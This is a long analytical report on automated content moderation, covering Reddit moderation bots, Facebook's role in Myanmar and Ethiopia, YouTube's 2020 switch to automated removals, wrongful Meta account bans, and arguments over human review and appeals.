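Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities over about five years before ChatGPT's release. About one in seven involved a case on which moderators had disagreed, and almost half of these disputed actions were in cases involving a bot. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. When a person made the final decision after a bot, the bot had usually removed the comment and a person had approved it in the next action.

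Many of these bots were simple keyword filters. One removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" as racist, although the writer was joking about himself. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes "tren", a string on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics. An LLM should avoid mistakes this crude, but these examples show how much the communities relied on people to correct their software. A forum with no active moderators would have left both comments down.

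The researchers also tested six LLMs on 24,000 past cases, half of which had ended in removal. Each model got the comment and the community's name, description and rules. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

These results probably understate what an LLM could do. The models received each comment without the surrounding conversation, and almost 40% of the comments in the full log were there because moderators had acted on an entire thread, which no model could detect from the text of one comment. The communities were also mostly political or controversial, and newer models are stronger than the six tested.

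Chou and colleagues describe an earlier study of 15 Reddit communities in which small models trained on moderators' past decisions reached between 72.5% and 77.9% accuracy. On average, they were 11.5 percentage points more accurate than larger models without this training. This supports OpenAI's point about trained classifiers, but the training used thousands of decisions from Reddit.

Moderators may care more about keeping the final decision than about a tool's accuracy, as 26 Facebook group moderators did in a study cited by *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026). In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), one moderator said that AI quickly finds duplicate and low-quality posts but also floods moderators with synthetic ones. Another refused to be interviewed and wrote that AI was "contaminating" Reddit. Two people are too few to represent moderators generally. None of these studies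 followed a live forum that let an LLM delete posts and suspend users without review, so there is little direct evidence of how members would react.

### The case for automating anyway

Volunteers who are about to close their forum can reasonably argue that they have no way to provide careful human review and that the forum will close without a model. Wrongly deleting a member's post does less harm than closing the forum, which takes the whole community away from everyone. The New York Times faced a milder version of this choice. In 2016 it could open comments on only about 10% of its articles, according to Google's *New York Times*, and Jigsaw says that Perspective later helped it triple the number.

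Poynter (2017) reported, however, that the Times relied on human moderators, who used the software's scores to choose which comments to review first. This example is better evidence for triage than for full automation. The volunteers' argument is strongest for a forum where nobody can spare even half an hour a day, but even that forum could hide posts automatically without suspending anyone.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, think that models should only assist human decisions. They argue that volunteers who stop applying their own rules lose the knowledge they need to revise them, and that a community may start writing its rules to suit the model. They also warn that moderators may keep the prompt secret to stop people getting around it, so members no longer know which rule the forum is enforcing. The paper offers no data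 on how often any of this happens. The loss of knowledge seems the most serious concern for a small forum, because its main advantage over Facebook is that the moderators know the members.

### When many forums share one model

If a forum wrongly removes someone's post, that person can usually go to another forum. This becomes harder if every forum uses the same model. Suppose five forums each have a false positive rate of 2%. If their errors were independent, the chance that all five would reject the same permitted post would be about three in a billion. If they used the same model with the same rule, the chance would be 2%. The average number of wrongful removals is the same in both cases, but a shared model concentrates them on the same people.

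Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes it partly to the fact that few organisations can afford to build their own systems, and volunteer forums certainly cannot. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the alternatives in each case. The paper models screening decisions such as hiring, where employers choose from the same applicants. Forums do not compete for a fixed number of members, so the result may not apply to them.

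Perspective is a real example of a shared error. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, while the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. Both scores are below Coral's threshold of 80%. But on every site that used Perspective, a Black woman who mentioned her identity in an angrier comment would have been closer to the site's threshold than a French man who did the same.

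In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere, and conclude that the objections are not decisive against it in general. For forums, one reason to agree is that separate models can share errors too, especially if they were trained on similar data. A single model that treated Black women fairly would also be better for them than five models that did not.

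Models like gpt-oss-safeguard reduce the problem somewhat because each forum writes its own rule. For instance, a forum for Black women could allow reclaimed slurs. But the rule does not change how well the model interprets a dialect or a new code word, so the model could still misread the same post on forums with very different rules. The forums would also share its false negatives, so someone who found a way to disguise abuse on one could use it on all the others.

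## Facebook in Myanmar and the cost of missed hate speech

A hateful post that a hobby forum's model misses may reach a few hundred people. Luo and colleagues warned of a far worse outcome, that a false negative could lead to violence. Facebook's role in the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, is the most serious case for testing that warning.

### The attacks of 2017

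In August 2017, Myanmar's army began what it called "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, security forces killed at least 10,000 people, about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide.

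The court also examined the army's activity on Facebook. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) describes a network of 43 pages that the military ran or was linked to. Between July and December 2017, 36 of them published over 10,000 pieces of hate speech, which portrayed the Rohingya as animals and as a threat to Buddhism. The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. UN investigators had concluded by 2024 that the military secretly ran the network, according to *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (The Star, 2024).

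The judges treated the campaign as evidence of genocidal intent. They said that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But by 14 votes to one they rejected the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide, because they were not satisfied that the posts directly called for genocide or that the people who wrote them specifically intended to destroy the Rohingya. A classifier that looked only for direct calls to kill would probably have let much of this material through. The court had no power to rule on Meta's conduct.

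Earlier investigators differed on how much Facebook mattered. In March 2018, the chair of a UN fact-finding mission spoke of the "determining role" of social media, as Time reported. The mission's report that August used the milder word "significant". According to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), the report also described decades of discrimination, and hate speech that the civilian government had failed to address. By then, Facebook had commissioned a consultancy, BSR, to assess its effect on human rights in the country. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) linked posts to offline violence but cautioned that the relationship was not fully understood.

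There is good evidence that hate speech on Facebook helped create the conditions for the attacks, but not that the army would have called off its operations if Facebook had deleted the posts.

### Software, reviewers and ranking

Facebook (2018) admitted when it published the BSR assessment that "we weren't doing enough" before that year. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that the assessment was less of an admission than the press reported. Neither document establishes how much of the failure was due to software, but other evidence helps separate the causes.

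Facebook's software was bad at Burmese. By the company's own count, the software detected only 13% of the hate speech that Facebook acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, and users reported the rest. In the third quarter of 2018, it detected 63% of the roughly 64,000 items Facebook acted on. These figures do not measure how much of all hate speech the software caught, because they leave out posts that neither the software nor any user noticed. Reuters reported in August 2018 that Facebook's translation tool had turned a Burmese post urging readers to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

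Better text classification alone would not have exposed the military network. A classifier evaluates a post's text, but discovering that the army secretly runs a page requires investigating the accounts behind it.

Facebook also had very few people who could check what the software missed. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese. According to Solomon's summary, Amnesty International concluded that Facebook had ignored repeated warnings. Weak software does not excuse this, because the people who warned the company had already detected the problem.

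Amnesty also found that Facebook's ranking algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya. Rohingya plaintiffs in the United States allege that Meta adjusted its algorithms to "boost" negative content because it increased engagement, according to the law firm Crowell. Outsiders still find amplification very hard to measure. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes months of monitoring that produced no reliable estimate, mainly because platforms disclose too little. Yet ranking can matter more than detection, because it can determine whether 50 people or a million see a missed post, which counts as one false negative either way.

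### A killing in Ethiopia

In some cases the link between particular posts and an attack is much closer. In November 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, men followed the chemistry professor Meareg Amare home from his university and shot him dead. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the first inciting post about him had appeared on Facebook three weeks earlier. Users identified him as Tigrayan, accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front and called him a snake. Some urged others to act quickly.

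According to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), the posts included photos of Meareg and his home address, and his son Abrham says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove them. A model that understood the language might have flagged an ethnic accusation next to a home address. But if Abrham is right, he had already reported the posts, and the decisive failure was in handling those reports.

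Facebook's local partners in Ethiopia had similar complaints. One said Facebook staff responded to a report by saying they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals could hurt a measure of user engagement.

Abrham Meareg and two other petitioners sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. The High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed. Nearly four years later, the parties were still disputing what evidence the petitioners could add, and the court scheduled a hearing on that question for 12 November 2026.

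The American case ended differently, but it also left the question of causation open. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Rohingya claims in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). The judges relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that the court could not hold Meta responsible for "the unfortunate realities of human nature", according to the Lemkin Institute. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Section 230 would protect Meta even if the plaintiffs could prove that its ranking had contributed to the attacks, so the ruling is not evidence that the ranking played no part.

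### Facebook in Myanmar since 2025

From August 2025 to July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar tested whether Facebook had improved. The group collected 232 posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya. It watched each post for a month, used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report those still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

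| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| First month, before the group reported anything | 132 | 100 |
| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

The first row is hard to interpret. Some authors may have deleted their own posts, and the sample leaves out anything Facebook blocked before the group could find it, as well as the most dangerous posts, which the group reported immediately. The results for reports are more informative. Facebook accepted three of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never answered the other eight. It reversed 13 of the rejections on appeal, so by its own later judgement at least those 13, about 15% of the 89, were wrong.

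Facebook rejected most of Human Rights Myanmar's reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group submitted them, and most of its appeals after exactly 156 hours. The group suspects that reports may have reached a deadline and closed automatically without any person or model assessing them. It cannot prove this, and other explanations, such as batch processing, would also fit.

Meta cut back automatic detection in January 2025, which makes user reports more important. Facebook's worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, and the share of removed content that Facebook found before users reported it fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Fewer wrongful removals probably account for some of the drop. But a system that depends more on reports works poorly in a country where Facebook rejects nearly all of them.

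It is unclear whether LLMs have narrowed the language gap. They could help a great deal, because a model that has learned some Burmese can apply a written rule without thousands of labelled Burmese examples. Meta claims broad language coverage but does not appear to have published error rates for Burmese, Amharic or Tigrinya. The Twitter audit tested GPT-5.1 in eight languages, but none of these three. Human Rights Myanmar's test overlapped with Meta's move to LLMs, but the group could not tell which decisions a model had made and had no matching test from before the change.

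Three-quarters of the posts it found contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, 61% accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat, and only about 1% called for imminent physical harm. This suggests that a model would need to recognize local slurs. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) gives the example of "Bengali", which in Myanmar is a slur that casts the Rohingya as foreigners but in most other places is the ordinary name of a language and a people. A model that recognized only the ordinary meaning would miss the attack, while one that flagged every use would remove posts about Bengali poetry.

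Posts can provoke violence against a group without containing hate speech against it. In October 2026, attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two Facebook clips went viral. In the clips, young men who seemed to be Rohingya called Malays cowards and dared them to come and fight. One of the men says someone misused his photo. Police believe the clips triggered the attack. If a hate speech classifier had flagged the clips, it would probably have been for insulting Malays, but Facebook needed to recognise that they were fabricated to protect the Rohingya.

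### What Facebook outages revealed in Germany

What the police believed in one case is weak evidence that posts cause violence, and Human Rights Myanmar does not claim that the posts it found did so. The best evidence comes from Germany, where *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examines attacks on refugees. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018), the study's data covered 3,335 attacks over two years, along with local wealth, newspaper sales, support for the far right and the number of refugees.

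Attacks and hostile posts might rise together because both follow the news. If a refugee commits a widely reported crime, some people may write angry posts and others may attack a shelter without having read the posts. Müller and Schwarz therefore compared similar municipalities with different levels of social media use. When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose, attacks increased more where more people used social media.

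That still leaves a problem. People in those places might react more strongly to the same news for some other reason. Outages help because a technical fault cuts off Facebook without changing who lives in a town or what its newspapers print. A simplified version of the comparison is

attacks = a + b × (posts × use) + d × (posts × use × outage)

Here "posts" is the amount of anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook at the time, "use" is local social media use, and "outage" is 1 during an outage and 0 otherwise. A positive b means hostile posts predict more attacks where use is higher. During an outage, the coefficient becomes b + d. Müller and Schwarz reported that outages "fully undo" the relationship, which means b + d is about zero. If local hostility alone explained the pattern, it should have continued while Facebook was down.

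Other checks support the same conclusion. The effect was weaker when other major news distracted people and stronger where users interacted more, and posts on subjects other than refugees had no such effect. The New York Times reported that places where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average had about 50% more attacks. That figure compares places, so it doesn't measure how many attacks deleting hateful posts would prevent.

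The study is strong evidence that social media can spread violence, but it has important limits as evidence about moderation. An outage removes everything on Facebook, including messages that might help organise an attack and hostile posts that no rule prohibits. An attack that does not happen during an outage might happen the following week. Major outages are also rare, so estimates based on them cannot be very precise. Müller and Schwarz dropped the words "fully undo" from the abstract of the published paper.

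A later study tests moderation more directly. In 2018 Germany began enforcing the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which required large platforms to delete certain hateful posts within 24 hours. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in an affected group after the law with changes in a less affected group over the same period. They linked the law to a 4% fall in the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees and found that it reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

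This result supports the claim that removing hate speech can prevent some violence, but two of the three researchers also wrote the first study, so it is not an independent replication. The law may also have made people more careful about what they posted, in which case the deletions would explain only part of the effect.

### The cost of one missed post

To set a removal threshold, a platform needs to know how much harm missing one more post would do. The German studies estimate the combined effect of many posts, and dividing that by the number of posts gives an average that may not match the effect of any single post.

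Suppose a campaign of 10,000 posts leads to one attack that would not otherwise have happened. On average, each post is responsible for one ten-thousandth of an attack. But if 9,999 posts would have had the same result, removing any one of them prevents nothing. If one post gives the victim's address and the attackers cannot find him without it, removing that post prevents the attack. The cost of missing a post in this sense is

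cost of a miss = harm to the people who see it + (chance that removal would prevent an attack × harm of the attack)

The first term matters even if no violence follows, because abuse hurts its targets. The second depends on who reads the post, how often they have already seen the same message, and whether people nearby are ready to act on it. For the same post, the second term could be close to zero in a quiet town and very large in Rakhine State in August 2017.

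A platform could respond by assuming the worst about every post, but it would then remove a lot of permitted speech. If it treated a miss as 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal, then under the cost rule it would remove any post with more than a 1% chance of being hateful. About 99 in 100 of the posts just above that threshold would be permitted speech.

It makes more sense to count some missed posts more heavily than others. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action, which Human Rights Myanmar used to select its posts, assesses speech by its context, the speaker's influence and intent, its content and form, how widely it spreads, and how likely it is to contribute to harm. A classifier that reads only the text has no access to most of this information. But a platform knows how many followers a page has and how many views a post gets, and it can find out which countries are at war. It could count a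 missed post on a page with 2.9 million followers in Myanmar much more heavily than the same words from an account that nobody reads. It could also set a lower threshold for urgent review than for deletion.

A well-chosen penalty for missed hate speech cannot compensate for a model that barely works in Burmese. With such a model, lowering the threshold for flagging posts would mostly produce more wrong flags, which people would have to sort. In early 2015, Facebook had two reviewers who could read Burmese.

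## Wrongful removals and bans

Facebook's main failure in Myanmar was leaving hate speech online. The opposite error, removing permitted speech, probably became much more common on YouTube in the spring of 2020, after the Covid-19 pandemic led YouTube and Facebook to send reviewers home and rely more on software. That shift is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment in full automation on large platforms.

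### YouTube and Facebook without their reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to check them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. With far fewer reviewers during Covid-19, YouTube let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some of them would be acceptable. It could instead have limited enforcement to what reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

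TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* has figures for the quarters before and after the change:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 (3.0%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

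People appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second. This suggests that software made more mistakes alone than it had when working with reviewers.

YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, 1.4% of all those it removed, but the figures do not show how many other removals were mistakes. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about half of all removals were mistakes. The true share is probably between those two figures, because people who knew they had broken the rules had less reason to appeal. To narrow the range, YouTube would have needed to check a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

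YouTube took people out of many decisions and lowered its standard of accuracy at the same time, so the results do not show how well the software of 2020 could have done with a stricter threshold. Removals for violent extremism, where YouTube had accepted more errors, rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The overall totals cover every kind of violation and do not include the harmful videos that the software missed.

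YouTube was more careful with penalties on accounts. It issued strikes for videos removed without human review only when it was very confident that they broke the rules. This fits the rule in the first section, under which a heavier penalty calls for a higher confidence threshold.

By September, YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), he said YouTube relied on people for more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

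Facebook's results are harder to interpret because it improved its software during the same months. Rosen (2020) reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first. He attributes the increase to better automation in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Many of the extra removals may have been correct, but he gives no error rate.

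Enforcement fell in areas where Facebook relied more on people. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that Facebook acted on 911,000 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first. The figure had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came too early for the reviewers' absence to explain it.

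Instagram recorded no appeals that spring. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Instagram removed about a million images as child nudity or sexual exploitation in the first quarter, and users won 16,200 appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten. If the error rate stayed the same, about 8,000 permitted images that users would previously have recovered remained offline. A low number of restorations can therefore mean that users had no way to complain.

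EFF concludes that appeals are essential, but its figures show that a company can also correct many wrongful removals by looking for them itself. In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 of the 8.7 million items it had removed as terrorist content, about 6%, without being prompted by an appeal.

### The account bans since 2025

A wrongful ban usually harms a user much more than the removal of one post. In the summer of 2025, the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that tens of thousands of people were complaining that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook. More than 500 had contacted the BBC. Meta had often accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation.

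Yassmine Boussihmed, who has a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost an account with over 5,000 followers that she had spent five years building, and lost clients as a result. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, could not reach his private support groups for 12 days. A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent two months accused of child sexual exploitation and feared the police would come to his door.

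The complaints continued in 2026. Constantin, citing the New York Times, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta accused her of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Meta also deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, a model could have classified it correctly and Meta would still have punished the wrong person.

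Users often did not know what to say in an appeal because Meta had not told them which post broke the rules. A 21-year-old woman in Texas could only guess that software had mistaken her and a friend, both in bikini tops, for children. Another user told ABC7 News that Meta rejected her appeal in less than a minute (*7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*). Some people paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, and still got no useful help.

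Asking a journalist for help worked better. Meta reversed bans after inquiries from the BBC, ABC7 News and the New York Times, which suggests that a closer look often revealed the mistake. But Instagram, which had apologised to Ryan and restored his account in July 2025, banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

Some of the bans may reflect stricter rules. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) reports a July 2025 change that allowed Meta to disable accounts for liking or saving child abuse content, so a user could lose an account without posting anything wrong. But the change cannot explain the bans Meta had already imposed that spring.

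The number of complaints does not show how often bans are wrong. Over 36,000 people had signed a petition about the bans by the time of the BBC's report, and more than 60,000 by July 2026, but signing does not prove that a ban was wrongful. Meta removed 4 million accounts worldwide in 2025 in connection with child exploitation, according to company figures reported by The Wire (2026). Even if 99% of those removals were correct, Meta would have falsely accused 40,000 people that year.

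### How much of this was AI

Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but it denied a wider problem. It gave a fuller explanation of a wrongful suspension during the 2026 American election campaign. On 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta first blamed unusually high activity. The next day, Meta said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and its "automated protections" had wrongly taken down the account.

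The evidence that software was responsible varies from case to case:

| Case | Evidence that software decided |
|---|---|
| YouTube removals in spring 2020 | YouTube said that it removed videos without human review |
| No Kings suspension | Meta blamed automated protections |
| Five bans raised by the New York Times | Meta said that its older tools had imposed them |
| Appeal rejected within a minute | The speed of the reply |
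| Bans reported to the BBC | The users' own belief; Meta did not comment |

The companies' own statements establish the first three, while the other two are inferences. A person could hardly assess an accusation of child exploitation in under a minute, so automation is the most likely explanation there. The BBC's cases are less clear, and in at least one a person shared the blame. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked Ryan's account in June 2025 and wrongly upheld the ban.

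These cases show what can happen when a company applies severe penalties to millions of accounts and gives users little chance to correct a mistake. They are not good evidence about Meta's new language models. Meta attributes the New York Times cases to older systems, and the No Kings suspension came from software that looks for suspicious activity and does not evaluate speech. None of the bans is known to have resulted from a hate speech classifier.

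### What courts and regulators have done

Brazil has gone furthest in challenging wrongful bans. Its federal prosecutors sued Meta on 21 October 2026, four days before the presidential runoff, to stop arbitrary bans and cuts in reach on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Prosecutors Sue Meta Over Bans*). *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral* (Nery, 2026) reports that the suit cites more than a thousand cases and asks for human review of the decisions. It also seeks a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) per account if Meta does not comply. There appears to be no ruling yet.

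In a separate dispute, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally. In its reply, Meta listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, whereas Hanson waited a week for her rejection.

Regulators elsewhere have mostly recorded complaints. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office confirmed that complaints from people locked out of their accounts had increased, according to Boston 25 News' *Back in Business*. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about online platforms in 2025. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, content or a service without properly explaining why. The regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several about explanations and complaint handling.

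Meta's Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban in June 2026. It upheld the ban of an Instagram account that had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. But the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) also raised concerns about due process. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly, and it banned the account only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. During the same period, other users were complaining that Meta had falsely accused them.

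More than 750 people and organisations sent comments on the case, and many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. The Board has no power to hear their appeals, but it said platforms should give detailed reasons for a ban, disclose any role automation played, let users explain themselves in writing, and prioritise human review for borderline cases.

A new case is closer to hate speech. On 2 December, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a review of a ban on an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders.

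### Who gets wrongly flagged, and why

On 28 June 2020, while YouTube was still relying heavily on software to moderate content, it blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube restored the channel within 24 hours and never gave a specific reason for the block. Radić suspected that software had misunderstood talk of "black against white", but nobody outside YouTube could confirm this.

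The incident led Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, to run two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. They then labelled 1,000 randomly chosen comments that at least one classifier had flagged. Of these, 82.4% were false positives, 11.9% were hate speech and the rest were unclear. One harmless comment began, "White's attack on Black is brutal."

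The 82.4% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of all chess comments wrongly flagged. One classifier, trained on tweets, flagged 1.25% of the comments. About 87% of those flags were wrong, or about 1.1% of all comments. The other, trained on posts from a white supremacist forum, wrongly flagged about 0.35% of all comments. Most flags were wrong even at these low rates because hate speech is so rare in chess discussions.

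EFF cites a figure from leaked Meta documents that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This figure is similarly ambiguous. If it means that 77% of deletions were wrong, the software may still have left up nearly all nonviolent Arabic posts.

Automated moderation can wrongly flag chess players' ordinary vocabulary. A more serious problem is that it can also flag people who repeat hateful words without endorsing them, as in the "subhumans" tweet from the Twitter audit. Philosophers call this mentioning a word, as opposed to using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that even then-recent language models often confused the two and flagged posts that argue against hatred (counter-speech). Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors.

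People who describe racism they have suffered also risk having their posts wrongly flagged. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (Lee, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) examined real posts from a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation systems, including LLMs, disproportionately flagged these descriptions as toxic. Human users disproportionately flagged them too, so replacing the software with people would not have solved the problem. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw this suppression came to view the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. Rewording the community's guidelines made people less likely to flag these posts.

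Dialect can also cause false positives. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times as likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive, with a larger gap for posts in African American English. One cause is that the people who label training data may mistake ordinary words in an unfamiliar dialect for insults. In *False Hopes in Automated Abuse Detection*, Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui give the example of "puta", which Spanish speakers can use as an interjection without misogynistic intent. EFF describes a similar problem in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, because companies and researchers have hired too few annotators who speak those languages.

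Penalties for repeat violations widen such gaps. Suppose a forum suspends any user who gets three flags in 100 posts. If it wrongly flags 2% of one user's permitted posts and 3% of another's, and the errors are independent, their chances of suspension are about 32% and 58%. The second user's error rate is 1.5 times as high, but the risk of suspension is about 1.8 times as high. The relative gap grows when errors are rarer. At rates of 0.1% and 0.15%, the second user is more than three times as likely to be suspended.

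LLMs probably make fewer of these errors than the classifiers of 2020, because they can use more context. A current model should correctly classify a comment about a chess game. In the 2026 tests described in earlier sections, gpt-5.4-mini flagged far fewer benign items than the older Llama-3.1-8B, and the models that Chou and colleagues tested rarely mistook permitted posts for intolerance.

But averages like these can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 1% of the hypothetical forum's permitted posts quote or describe hate speech, and a model wrongly flags half of them. These errors add only half a percentage point to the model's false positive rate, but they amount to almost 5,000 wrong flags a day, many of them on posts by people who have just received abuse. To find such errors, developers have to report results separately for quoted slurs, accounts of discrimination and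 each dialect.

### EFF's case for transparency and appeal

In April 2020, EFF argued that the emergency use of automated moderation should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. But in July 2026, York and McSherry (2026) wrote for EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that automation had become permanent and that the question was under what conditions companies should use it. They accept that it can spare people from viewing disturbing material and might one day reduce mistakes. However, many of the safeguards campaigners requested in 2020 still do not exist.

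In a second article, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, York and McSherry (2026) recommend that software help human moderators, not replace them. They want companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, and have human moderators decide appeals promptly. They also ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, because such a law could force platforms to remove more lawful speech.

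Their recommendations are stricter than the Santa Clara Principles, the standards from civil society groups that they draw on. The principles allow a company to remove posts or suspend accounts without human review when it has "sufficiently high confidence" in the process. Under that standard, a platform could remove obvious spam automatically but still need people to judge an alleged slur. This seems more workable than involving a person in every decision, provided the company publishes the error rates behind its confidence.

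A former member of Meta's adult nudity team responded to EFF on the blog of Checkstep, a company that sells moderation tools. The team received over a million pieces of content a day, so the writer thinks the work had to be automated and stay automated. About 1,250 people could review a million items in an eight-hour day if each reviewed 100 an hour, the rate used in the Twitter audit. That would be expensive for one kind of content, but not impossible for Meta. The writer agrees with EFF about transparency and appeals.

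Another reply is that human reviewers also make mistakes, so a right to human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In the first three months of 2020, before YouTube's first full quarter without its usual reviewers, one in four appeals succeeded. Meta also says its new models make fewer mistakes than its staff. Ryan's human reviewer got his case wrong, and the users in the study by Lee and colleagues flagged descriptions of racism just as the software did.

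An appeal can help even if people are no more accurate than software, as long as the second decision does not just repeat the first. Suppose a platform wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. A reviewer who looks at each case afresh and corrects 80% of the errors would leave 200 people banned. If the original model reviewed the same information again, it would probably repeat most of its mistakes. A different model might do better, and so might the original if it could read the user's explanation. Hanson and Ryan needed a reviewer, human or software, to consider new information.

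Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that having a person review every complaint is counterproductive, and that human review should mainly be used to improve automated systems as a whole. That could work well for misread chess comments or dialect, where one correction prevents thousands of errors. It helps much less in a case like Rodney's, which depended on who controlled her account.

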